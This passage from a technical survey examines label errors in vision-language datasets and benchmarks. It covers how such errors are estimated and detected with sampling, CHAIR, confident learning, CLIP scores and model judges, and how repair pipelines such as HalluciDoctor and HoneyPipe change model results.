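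Volkov and colleagues then scored three vision-language models and several other models against the old and new labels. Under the new labels, a prediction counted as correct if it matched any class present in the image. The first three models in the table are vision-language models, and the last two are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own training labels. The last two columns cover images that contain a single class.

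| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | New labels, where the old label was right | New labels, where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

The vision-language models gained 5 to 6 points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. The more lenient scoring can explain part of the rise, since naming any of several objects now counts, but it can't easily explain the last column. EVA-02 beat GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images whose old label was right and trailed it by more than 10 on images whose old label was wrong. We would expect this if EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors from the training images.

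However, the new labels may favor vision-language models a little, because the annotators could see suggestions from models, including multimodal ones during a later check. The group first relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026). When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on difficult images, they adopted or added its answer about half of the time. GPT-4o may often have been right, but people may also defer to a plausible suggestion.

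ImageNet's problems affect tests that reuse its classes with new pictures. To estimate how much, Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and an image-text matching model gave the same answer. This shared answer differed from the test label for 14.8% of the ImageNet-A images, and from the corrected label for 2.6% of the ImageNet images of the same classes. Across six derived tests, the disagreement rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate for ImageNet images of the same classes. Volkov and colleagues conclude that derived tests inherit and amplify labelling errors.

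The evidence from some of the tests is too weak for this conclusion. The comparison assumes that the two models make the same mistake about as often on a derived test as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they fooled a classifier. The excess on ImageNet-A corresponds to about 433 wrong labels among 7,500 images, or 5.8%, which is compatible with the 10% that Guo's annotator found. The two studies therefore agree better than the ratio of 5.8 suggests.

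### Comparing noisy with cleaned training data

Studies that clean training data usually train one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then compare the two models' benchmark scores. The effect of wrong test labels on this comparison depends on whether they resemble the errors that the cleaning removed.

If the test errors are unrelated to the training errors, they mostly make the difference look smaller. On a yes/no test where a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, a true gain of $g$ appears as

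$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

With 5% of the test labels flipped, a 2-point gain looks like 1.8 points. Effects probably shrank in the same way in the experiments where GPT-4o falsified training answers, since nothing would have led it to reproduce COCO's mistakes. Wrong test labels are therefore unlikely to have caused the large drops those experiments found.

If the training and test data share label errors, a model trained on corrected labels loses points for no longer repeating them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares document classification accuracy on the dataset's own test split with accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N, a set of new documents. LayoutLMv3, fine-tuned on the original labels, was 11.1 points less accurate on the new documents. After the researchers corrected the labels and trained it again, the difference was at most 0.3 points. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have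 come from shared label errors.

Four vision-language models that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset showed the opposite pattern and were 36 to 41 points more accurate on the fresh set than on the original test with its original labels. Label errors may explain only part of this difference, because the fresh documents may also be easier to classify. Label errors also don't fully explain the fine-tuned models' results. Seven of these models, which classify documents by their appearance, were still 9 to 20 points worse on the fresh set after retraining on corrected labels.

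Wrong test labels also make some results on image instruction data hard to interpret. When Wang, Meng and colleagues replaced LLaVA-Instruct with conversations that GPT-4V had written from the images, LLaVA-1.5's POPE score fell by 1.9 points. The drop could reflect errors in POPE's labels rather than a small increase in hallucination, since correcting those labels changed the F1 scores of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested by between −0.6 and +5.5 points. A model that had become less likely to call a keyboard a laptop could easily lose 1.9 points on the original labels and gain on the corrected ones. Scoring both versions of LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE would help to show whether hallucination increased.

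Shared errors can also exaggerate the benefit of cleaning. If the same model judge cleans the training data and writes the test labels, a model trained on the cleaned data may score higher by reproducing the judge's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues warn of a similar problem with benchmarks annotated by the kind of model they evaluate.

A test with correct labels can still mismeasure the effect of training if it leaves out the questions that training has affected. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated pairs of yes/no questions from COCO and another annotated dataset, and collected the pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to get wrong. In a sample of 100, 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong label, and 18 were ambiguous. They then trained the model on its apparent failures, either with unchecked labels or with labels that three model judges had confirmed.

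| Training data | Correct on held-out failures | Correct on independently labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Unchecked failures | About 76% | 80.8% |
| Checked failures | 82.8% | 92.4% |

The held-out failures were pairs that the original model had got wrong, so they could show what the training fixed but almost nothing about what it broke. On them, training on unchecked failures looks nearly as good as training on checked ones. The second test used 747 pairs chosen regardless of whether the model had failed them. One of the researchers labelled these pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The model did worse on them after training on unchecked failures than it had before.

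Most of the damage was to negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster in this picture?" when the picture has none. The original model got 88% of these right, and the model trained on unchecked failures got 4% right. The five benchmarks Qi and Wang used during development, including RePOPE, had not revealed the problem.

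## How wrong answers are found

At a minute per example, one person would need about 200 working years to check the 24.3 million examples in FineVision. Developers therefore check a sample by hand, or have a program pick out suspicious answers. Checking a sample gives an estimate of the error rate but finds few of the errors. A program can search the whole dataset, but it misses some errors and flags many correct answers.

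### Checking a sample by hand

The reviewer sees the image, the question and the target answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ randomly chosen examples is wrong, the usual 95% interval for the error rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

Suppose reviewers check 400 answers and find 24 wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, give or take 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3.7% and 8.3%. This margin is about the same whether the dataset has 100,000 examples or 24 million. Halving it takes four times as many reviews.

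The interval accounts only for sampling error, but reviewers also make mistakes. Guo tested an annotator on images whose correct labels were already known. The annotator marked no correct labels as wrong but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones. A reviewer who missed errors at that rate would report an error rate of 6% when the true rate was about 8.4%.

Random sampling is also bad at exposing errors that are rare but systematic. FineVision has more than 200 sources, so the average source supplies less than 0.5% of the examples. Suppose a faulty conversion script made half the answers false in a source that supplies 0.5%. A random sample of 400 would contain about two examples from that source, with a 13% chance of containing none. A reviewer who saw one wrong answer would probably take it for an isolated mistake. Thirty examples drawn from that source alone would include about 15 wrong answers,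 which would lead the reviewer to the script.

Sampling by source can still give an overall error rate. If source $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of the dataset and has an error rate of $p_s$, the overall rate is $\sum_s w_s p_s$. The drawback is the amount of work, since 30 examples from each of 200 sources means 6,000 reviews.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, reduced the number of reviews needed by choosing where to look next after each one. Their main dataset has 33,403 species labels from wildlife cameras in Kenya. They grouped the records by label and camera station because errors clustered at particular stations. Their method predicts each group's error rate, then samples more often from large groups whose predictions are uncertain. A weighting step corrects for the uneven sampling. The auditor can stop at any point, and the confidence interval will still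 be valid.

With this method, estimating the error rate to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence took a median of 603 reviews. The textbook formula required 1,481, even with the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know. Serfling's inequality, a bound that avoids the textbook formula's approximation, required 4,154. The same method should work for instruction data grouped by source and question type, as long as errors cluster there too.

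Lin and colleagues also show why an error rate may not be enough. The original Kenyan labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels. Mistaking cattle for lions inflates the score far more than confusing two common species. In instruction data, a misspelt shop name and a false "no" about a bicycle also each count as one error, though their effects on a model may be very different.

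### Comparing mentioned objects with a list

For images with object labels, a program can check whether the objects mentioned in a description are in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), because older measures, which compare a caption with human ones, could give a high score to a caption with an invented object. A caption that put a woman with a phone on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on one such measure, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54.

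The program turns each word into its singular form and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of 80 COCO categories, so "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as one item, to avoid finding a dog. It then looks for each category in COCO's object labels and in the human captions for the same image. CHAIR has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the references}}{\text{all mentioned objects}},$$

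$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with at least one such object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

The caption "A person with an umbrella walks past a taxi, a bicycle and a dog" mentions five objects, counting the taxi as a car. The imagined street photograph contains no dog, so one of the five is false and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5, or 20%. If COCO's annotators had overlooked the bicycle and no human caption mentioned it, the program would count two false objects and report 40%. If the caption left out the dog, it would be entirely true, but the missing bicycle label would still give it a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 25% and a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 100%.

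More generally, let $h$ be the share of mentioned objects that are really absent, and $u$ the share of the correctly mentioned ones that the references lack. The measured rate is

$$h + (1-h)\,u.$$

If 5% of the objects a model mentions are not in the picture ($h$), and the annotations miss 10% of the mentioned objects that are ($u$), the CHAIR score is 14.5%, and about two thirds of the objects it flags are in the picture. This is why Rohrbach and colleagues combined labels with captions. For example, COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people call both "table". Using either source alone gave higher rates, which they judged incorrect in practice.

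CHAIR can't detect a wrong colour, position or count, and it ignores anything outside its 80 categories, such as the bakery. Researchers have also changed what the second version counts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses it to measure the share of whole captions that contain a false object, with captions of up to 512 tokens. An invented object then counts the same in a long description as in a single sentence.

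A program that checks a description against the same labels used to write it will miss any mistake in those labels. If a backpack is labeled as a suitcase in the COCO boxes used to create LLaVA-Instruct, both the description and CHAIR's reference list will include a suitcase, and CHAIR will not flag the error.

### Confident learning

A trained model can also provide evidence against a label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a set of labels and a model's probabilities for every class. The probabilities for an example must come from a model that didn't train on it, so Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every part had predictions.

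The method first sets a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability of $j$ among the examples $X_j$ that carry that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p(j \mid x).$$

For each example, it then looks for classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, it takes the most probable one, and if there are none, it leaves the example out of the count. Separate thresholds are useful because a model may generally assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

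Suppose a dataset has 200 pictures of traffic lights, half labelled "red" and half "green", and the thresholds are 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. A picture labelled "green" to which the model gives 85% red and 15% green counts as red. One with 70% red and 30% green reaches neither threshold. The full count might look like this:

| Label in the dataset | Counted as red | Counted as green | Not counted |
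|---|---|---|---|
| Red (100 pictures) | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Green (100 pictures) | 12 | 68 | 20 |

The method flags the groups of 4 and 12 pictures. To estimate the total errors, it scales each row up to its 100 pictures, which gives 5 wrong "red" labels and 15 wrong "green" ones, or 10% of the dataset. A developer can then remove or review the most suspicious pictures first.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known datasets and showed each flagged example they checked to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The share was 54% for ImageNet (2,916 of 5,440) but only 20% for CIFAR-10 (54 of 275). For about half of the confirmed ImageNet errors, most workers chose only the label the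 model suggested.

The 2,916 confirmed errors make up 5.8% of ImageNet's validation images. Volkov and colleagues later relabelled every image and found an error rate of 11.1%, so confident learning probably missed about half of the wrong labels, though the two studies define an error slightly differently.

Many of the false alarms were unusual pictures with correct labels. One showed a small part of an old sewing machine, and another showed an aeroplane from inside its cockpit. A model assigns a low probability to the correct class for such pictures because its training data contains few like them.

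The method also assumes class-conditional noise, so it can fail when errors depend on the image. Suppose annotators labelled 80 of 100 distant red lights "green". A model trained on three quarters of the data will learn this mistake and repeat it on the remaining quarter. The method will then miss the 80 wrong labels and, if the model is confident enough, flag the 20 correct ones.

### Ranking answers by loss

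Confident learning needs a fixed list of classes, but a developer can compute the loss of any text. The simplest detector calculates the average loss per token of each target answer and sends the answers with the highest loss to a reviewer.

When each label is a single category, low classifier confidence in the label is a sign of error. Guo ranked ImageNet's validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave the label. Among the lowest-ranked 4%, 58% of the labels were wrong, about five times the overall rate, but this group contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

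In a long answer, one false word hardly changes the average loss per word. Suppose a description has 100 words, and 99 of them have a loss of 0.5 each. If the last word is a true but slightly unexpected "bicycle" with a loss of 1.5, the average is 0.51. If it is a false "dog" with a loss of 3.9, the average is 0.53. An unusual writing style could easily raise the average more than the false word does.

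Looking at each word's loss separately creates a different problem. A high loss means that the model gave the word a low probability, but improbable words are often true. An invented traffic light in a street scene gets a low loss because traffic lights are common there, while a real zeppelin over the same street gets a high one. The self-validation method partly avoids this problem by prompting a trained model to judge whether an answer is correct, instead of measuring how probable the answer is.

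In *LEMoN*, Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024) compared such detectors on class labels and captions. About 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were human mistakes, and the researchers replaced about 40% of the captions with captions from other pictures. To apply confident learning to captions, they sorted them into 100 clusters of similar meaning and treated each cluster as a class. Datamap, which is related to loss ranking, tracks how well a model fits each label during training. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%.

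| Detector | CIFAR-10 labels | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 89.6% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Datamap | 98.2% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| Image-text similarity | 92.2% | 93.8% | 94.8% |

The first two detectors lose most of their advantage over guessing when the labels are sentences, even though a caption from another picture is usually entirely wrong. A single false noun in an otherwise accurate paragraph should be much harder for them to detect.

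### Image-text similarity scores

The last row of the table uses CLIP, a pair of networks that converts images and texts into vectors. Its developers trained it to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $w$, the similarity score is

$$S = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A developer computes this score for every example and removes or reviews the examples that score lowest. The method has become popular for filtering web data because it doesn't require training a new model.

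The detection method did much worse on natural errors than on swapped captions. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the 200 examples it ranked most suspicious in the original validation and test sets. Only 19.5% of the flagged COCO captions and 32.5% of the flagged Flickr30k captions were wrong. Natural errors are rarer than the swapped captions, which made up 40% of the synthetic test, and are usually subtler than a caption from another picture.

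LEMoN, their own method, also looks at similar examples. If a picture of a train is captioned "This is a plane from the front view", the most similar pictures in the dataset will mostly have captions about trains, and the most similar captions will mostly belong to pictures of planes. Both comparisons make the caption more suspicious. Of the 200 COCO captions LEMoN flagged, 25.5% were wrong, as were 41.0% of those it flagged in Flickr30k. Its lead over plain similarity on COCO is small enough to be due to chance.

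The choice of scoring model also strongly affects which pairs are removed. In *Mixture-of-Scores* (2025), Wu, Tan and colleagues used several versions of CLIP and related models to score the pairs in CC3M, a set of web images with captions. They found almost no overlap between the sets of pairs that different models would remove, even when each removed half of the dataset. This presumably counts only pairs that every model would remove, because two random halves of a dataset would share about half their pairs. But the models' rankings also differed widely, with the standard deviation of a pair's rank across models ranging from 4 to 46 on a scale from 1 to 100.

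The models agreed most on captions that clearly matched the image or clearly didn't. They disagreed most on partial matches, rare objects and crowded scenes. A description with one invented detail is a partial match, so the scores are least consistent on a very common kind of error in instruction data. Larger models did not reliably give better scores.

Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *ZINA* that small corrections barely change CLIP-based scores. They had models find and correct false words in image descriptions, then scored the results. LLaVA-1.5, which found almost none of the errors, got 64.0, and the best system got 66.1. CLIP also reads no more than 77 tokens at once, so *ZINA* averages the scores of the separate sentences. Splitting the text can leave a sentence such as "It is parked on the left" without the noun that "it" refers to. Short answers are also hard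 to score, because a scoring model can't judge "No" without the question.

### Model judges and hallucination detectors

A model judge receives the image, the question and the target answer, and is prompted to check whether the answer is right. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags.

Guo measured both against human relabelling for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an image as mislabelled only if both models flagged it.

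| Images | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 68% | 47% |
| ImageNet images that sets of models got wrong | 50% | 86% | 68% |
| ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard | 32% | 76% | 40% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | Not reported | 7% |

Even on random images, the judges missed more than half of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of about 14. A developer who tested these judges on one kind of image and used them on another could be very wrong about how many errors remained.

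The judges' precision was also higher on the difficult images in the second row than on random ones, because half of the difficult images had wrong labels to begin with. But by a rough calculation from the published figures, the judges wrongly flagged 11% of the correct labels among the difficult images, compared with about 3% among the random ones.

A fine-grained hallucination detector is designed to find the exact words that are false. To train and test one, Wada and colleagues collected 6,854 descriptions by 12 models and had 211 annotators mark each false word and its type, such as object, attribute or number. In their system, ZINA, one model lists suspicious words and a program tags them in the text. A second model then confirms or rejects each tag and can suggest a replacement for the tagged words.

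ZINA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45.2% on 400 test samples. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 29.4%. The test was strict, since a model had to identify both the word and the type of error correctly. Wada and colleagues report that ZINA still often misses errors, possibly because the second model is too cautious.

Both systems also received a detailed human description of each image. GPT-4o scored 27.0% without the image, so it evidently got most of its information by comparing the two texts. This reliance on human descriptions is a serious limitation for cleaning training data, because a developer who already had an accurate description of every image could use it as the target answer.

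### When most answers are correct

Detectors have much higher precision on a test full of errors than they would on a typical dataset. Wada and colleagues also ran ZINA on MHaluBench, where the task is to judge whole sentences. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 68% of its sentences contain a hallucination. The table compares ZINA with Self-Check, which asks Gemini to reason about each sentence, and UniHD, which has a GPT model check claims with tools such as an object detector. The last column shows the calculated precision if only 5% of the sentences were wrong and the detectors otherwise performed the same.

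| Detector | Precision | Recall | Correct sentences flagged | Precision at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Check (no examples in the prompt) | 89% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| UniHD | 87% | 91% | 29% | 14% |
| ZINA | 90% | 93% | 24% | 17% |

The same thing happens with a detector that rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers are wrong, and the detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones.

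| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct answers | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 7,750 | 92,250 | 100,000 |

Only 3,000 of the 7,750 flagged answers, or about 39%, are wrong. For an error rate $\pi$, a recall $r$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 76%, while raising recall from 60% to 100% would raise it only to 51%.

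A precision of 39% can still be useful, because reviewers who check flagged answers will find errors almost eight times as often as in a random sample. Deleting every answer the judge flagged would lower the error rate from 5% to about 2.2%, but it would also remove 4,750 correct answers. That loss may be small in a large dataset if the correct answers are ordinary, but false alarms tend to fall on unusual examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic deletion could remove rare concepts, dialect phrases and pictures of minority groups. They recommend using detectors to find candidates for expert review.

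### Errors that judge and writer share

The calculation treats all wrong answers as equally easy to detect. When a model wrote the answers, the model judging them may have the same weaknesses, as GPT-4o did when Saito and colleagues had it score its own captions.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong answers confuse left and right. The judge makes the same mistake, so it flags only 10% of them. To reach 60% recall overall, it must flag 72.5% of the other 4,000. After the developer deletes everything flagged, 900 left-right errors and 1,100 others remain. Left-right errors now make up 45% of the wrong answers, up from 20%. They are also systematic, so a new model can easily learn them.

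A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each had the rates in the example and erred independently, 88% of the answers that both flagged would be wrong, but these would include only 36% of all the wrong answers. Two judges that both confuse left and right would approve the same false answers. The same limit applies to HalluciDoctor, which cross-checks details with several vision-language models.

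Developers can look for shared errors by having people review some of the answers that the judge approved. In the example, about 9 of 400 such answers would be wrong. Because that count is small, the estimate of missed errors among all the approved answers would range from about 700 to 3,300, which puts the judge's recall between 47% and 81%. Dividing the 400 reviews among question types would show more clearly whether the missed errors are concentrated in one type, such as questions about left and right.

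## Repairing or removing wrong answers, and what models gain

Once a detector has flagged an answer, a developer can delete the example, cut out the false part, or write a new answer. Deletion takes little work but loses a usable image and question. Repair keeps them but can replace one mistake with another. Some models trained on cleaned data improved a great deal and others not at all. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the cleaning ever checked the answers against the images or against a second answer.

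### Cutting false phrases out of a description

Yu and colleagues built HalluciDoctor to repair LLaVA-Instruct without human annotators. It relies on the tendency of vision-language models to give conflicting answers when asked about something that isn't in the image.

A parser first breaks a description into short pieces, each an object, an attribute or a relation, such as "man next to river". ChatGPT writes a question for each piece that the piece would answer. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) then answer the question from the image, without seeing the description. A small language model called BEM scores how well each answer matches the piece, from 0 to 1. If $m$ models give the answers $b_1, \dots, b_m$ to the question about piece $a$, the consistency score of the piece is the average of its match scores:

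$$C(a) = \frac{B(a, b_1) + \dots + B(a, b_m)}{m},$$

where $B(a, b)$ is the BEM score for piece $a$ and answer $b$. If the average is below 0.5, HalluciDoctor treats the piece as false. ChatGPT then deletes it and smooths the sentence, with instructions not to put anything in its place.

The table applies this to a description of the imagined street photograph, with invented scores.

| Piece | Answers from the three models | Match scores | Average | Result |
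|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxi at the light | A taxi / A cab / A car | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.83 | Kept |
| Dog outside the bakery | A bicycle / Nothing / A dog | 0.1, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.37 | Deleted |
| Umbrella in a pedestrian's hand | An umbrella / A bag / Nothing | 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.37 | Deleted |

The umbrella is real, but two of the models missed it. Losing this detail may do little harm, since training a model on details it can't make out seems to make it more likely to invent others. A question like "What is waiting outside the bakery?" is a worse problem because it assumes that something is waiting there. Three models with similar training could all wrongly answer "a dog", and the false detail would go undetected. Yu and colleagues also told ChatGPT to avoid "how many" questions, which makes wrong counts harder to catch.

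The threshold matters a lot. Yu and colleagues repaired the data with five different thresholds and trained MiniGPT-4 on each version. The error rate in the table is the average of six measures of false objects, relations and attributes in the model's descriptions. The MME score is the sum of the scores on the two halves of that yes/no benchmark.

| Threshold | Average error rate | MME score |
|---|---|---|
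| No repair | 21.7% | 1148.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1153.2 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1178.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1207.2 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1012.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739.1 |

At settings above 0.5, the repair deletes so much true content that the model's MME score falls sharply, while its error rate hardly changes. Choosing the setting by error rate alone would therefore have led to the worst one. Yu and colleagues chose 0.5 using the same two measures they report, so their results probably look slightly better than they should.

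### How much cleaner, and by whose labels?

At the 0.5 threshold, the share of LLaVA-Instruct sentences with a false object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. The next table also gives the errors MiniGPT-4 made in describing 500 new photographs after training on the original or the repaired data.

| Sentences with a false | Training data, before → after repair | MiniGPT-4, original → repaired data |
|---|---|---|
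| Object | 28.1% → 8.3% | 35.0% → 19.6% |
| Relation | 36.0% → 20.7% | 34.8% → 20.5% |
| Attribute | 33.7% → 17.1% | 26.3% → 21.9% |

A second model, mPLUG-Owl, improved less. Its share of sentences with a false object fell from 32.6% to 22.2%.

Models supplied some of the reference labels behind these figures, which extend the CHAIR measure to relations and attributes. For the training data, Grounding DINO, an object detector, labelled the objects, and BLIP, an image-text model, judged the relations and attributes. Two of HalluciDoctor's three checking models are successors to BLIP. If BLIP and its successors all fail to recognize that one person is handing another an umbrella, the repair deletes a true statement and the measured error rate falls.

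The object figures are safer, because the detector doesn't belong to that family. But small objects are hard for both the detector and the checking models. If they all missed a real clock, it would count as an error before the repair and as a success after it. Some of the 28.1% may therefore be true, which might help explain why Zhai and colleagues, who studied the same dataset, said that GPT-4 had added no false objects.

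A manual check also found an improvement, though a smaller one than the automatic check found. People rated 200 instructions from each version, and the total accuracy score rose from 371 to 451, while the total quality score fell slightly from 412 to 405. If each answer could earn up to 3 points, as in another human test by Yu and colleagues, average accuracy rose from about 1.9 to 2.3 out of 3.

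The repair also shortened the texts by 9%. In one description of a girl reading on the floor, it removed a bird near the top of the scene, but also the positions of two chairs. The experiments with DOCCI's descriptions showed that shorter target answers reduce errors by themselves. A 9% cut is too small to explain why MiniGPT-4 produced 44% fewer sentences with false objects, and Yu and colleagues describe the test descriptions as similar in length. Still, a version with the same number of phrases deleted at random would have been a useful control.

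MiniGPT-4 was used to help select which phrases to delete and was then trained on what was left. The repair therefore removed some details that MiniGPT-4 couldn't detect. That may be why it gained more than mPLUG-Owl, which wasn't used in the checking.

### Adding examples instead of fixing them

Correcting wrong answers does not change which objects tend to appear together in a dataset's images. If cars nearly always appear with roads, a model can still learn to mention a car whenever it detects a road, even if every description is accurate. Yu and colleagues tried to break such associations by pasting objects into scenes where they rarely appear.

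For an object that descriptions often invent, such as a car, they find its most frequent companion, say a road, and count how often the two appear together ($n^*$). For every other object $i$, they count its appearances with cars ($n_i$) and with roads ($m_i$). They score the object by multiplying one factor that favours rare partners of the car by another that favours common partners of the road:

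$$S_i = \frac{n^*}{\max(n_i, 1)} \cdot \frac{m_i}{n^*} = \frac{m_i}{\max(n_i, 1)},$$

as long as neither count exceeds $n^*$. If cows appear with roads 200 times and with cars 10 times, their score is 20. Sofas, with counts of 2 and 1, score 2. A program would therefore insert a generated car into a picture with cows, where a car is unusual but plausible, and the description would gain a sentence saying that the image also contains a car.

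LRV-Instruction, which Liu, Lin and colleagues built from Visual Genome's region captions, takes the opposite approach. It adds negative examples, in which the instruction refers to something that isn't in the image and the target answer points this out. Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on all of these datasets and reported accuracy and F1 on POPE. Because half of POPE's labels are "yes", these two figures determine how often each model answered "yes" about an absent object. The last column gives that share, averaged over the test's three variants.

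| MiniGPT-4 trained on | Sentences with a false object | MME score | "Yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 35.0% | 1148.9 | 52% |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9% | 1161.9 | 69% |
| Repaired LLaVA-Instruct | 19.6% | 1207.2 | 34% |
| Repaired, with inserted objects | 16.6% | 1276.0 | 27% |

After training on LRV-Instruction, a dataset designed to teach models to answer "no", MiniGPT-4 invented fewer objects in its descriptions but, oddly, answered "yes" more often when asked about absent ones. GPT-4 rated those descriptions as less detailed, which may be why they contained fewer inventions. Negative examples can still help, since Hu and colleagues raised the same model's POPE accuracy by 23 points by training it on questions about the objects it tended to invent. It probably matters how closely the negative examples resemble the questions a model later gets. A rival team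 ran this test of LRV-Instruction, so the result calls for some caution.

Repair made the model more accurate but also less likely to report that an object was present. By the same calculation, it reported about 81% of the objects labeled as present, down from about 87%. Some of those labels are wrong, so part of this drop may be an improvement.

### Writing new answers

Zhang and colleagues went further with HoneyPipe, the pipeline that produced Honey-Data-15M, and had models write new answers for most of the dataset.

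The first filters check the image and the question. Simple rules remove tiny pictures, pictures with extreme proportions, and repeated text. Then Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open vision-language model, checks whether each image and its question belong together. One rejected example asked about the natural elements of a tranquil landscape, but the picture showed a person on an escalator. Another asked for the second-largest party in a pie chart of Italy's parliament. The target answer was "M5S, 25%", but the chart had no legend to identify the parties.

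This filter doesn't receive the target answer, so it can't reject examples for having wrong answers. It can also reject examples whose answers are right. Zhang and colleagues show one that pairs a picture of Saturn with the question of who discovered its moon Titan. The answer, "Huygens", is correct, but the filter removed the example because the picture doesn't help to answer the question.

For most of the remaining examples, the researchers then strip phrases such as "Answer directly" from the question and have Qwen2.5-VL-72B or a smaller version write a step-by-step answer, with no further instructions. Sources for reading text and detecting objects skip both this rewriting and the check that follows it, so a scooter mislabeled as a motorcycle in an old detection dataset would remain mislabeled.

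The check compares the new answer's conclusion with the original's. If they agree, the example enters the dataset. If they don't, a stronger proprietary model writes a longer solution, and the pipeline repeats the comparison. The pipeline deletes any example that fails again, on the assumption that it is wrong, unsolvable or too expensive to fix.

Both rounds use the original answer as the standard, which is a problem when that answer is wrong. The table shows what can happen to a question about the colour of a red traffic light.

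| Original answer | Rewrite concludes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Kept, with a correct explanation |
| Red | Green | Goes to the stronger model, which will probably say "red" and save the example |
| Green | Red | Goes to the stronger model, which will probably say "red" too, so the pipeline deletes the example |
| Green | Green | Kept, now with an argument for the wrong colour |

In the third row, two models produce the right answer and the pipeline discards both. A better second model would make that outcome more likely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the check discards some correct rewrites, but they attribute this to differences in format, units and wording, which are easier to fix than a wrong original answer.

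The check can still clean a dataset well. Suppose 10% of the originals and 20% of the rewrites are wrong, the errors are independent, and two wrong answers coincide a quarter of the time. Then 72.5% of the examples pass the first round, and only 0.7% of those are wrong. The failures consist of the following:

| Original | Rewrite | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 18% |
| Wrong | Right | 8% |
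| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 1.5% |

The second round can recover most of the 18%, but not the 8%. For yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match, 2.7% of the examples that pass are wrong. This figure could be much higher if the rewriting model makes the same errors as whoever wrote the original answers. A developer could recover some of the 8% with little manual work by having a person review the cases where the two models agree but contradict the original answer.

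All this applies only to questions with a definite answer. For descriptions and other open questions, the checking model is told to keep the new answer unless it is clearly irrelevant, so a long description that mentions a dog not in the image would pass. The instructions also allow rounding differences of up to 0.1, which is harmless for the total on a receipt but would let 0.3 pass for 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of checking model matters by running three models on about 83,800 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept 69,198 of them, and the other two also kept 91% of those. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the flaws in the rejected examples are mostly objective. But all three models are from the Qwen family, and they compared the rewrites with the same originals. If an original was wrong, all three would correctly flag a conflict and reject a good rewrite.

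### What the rewriting improved

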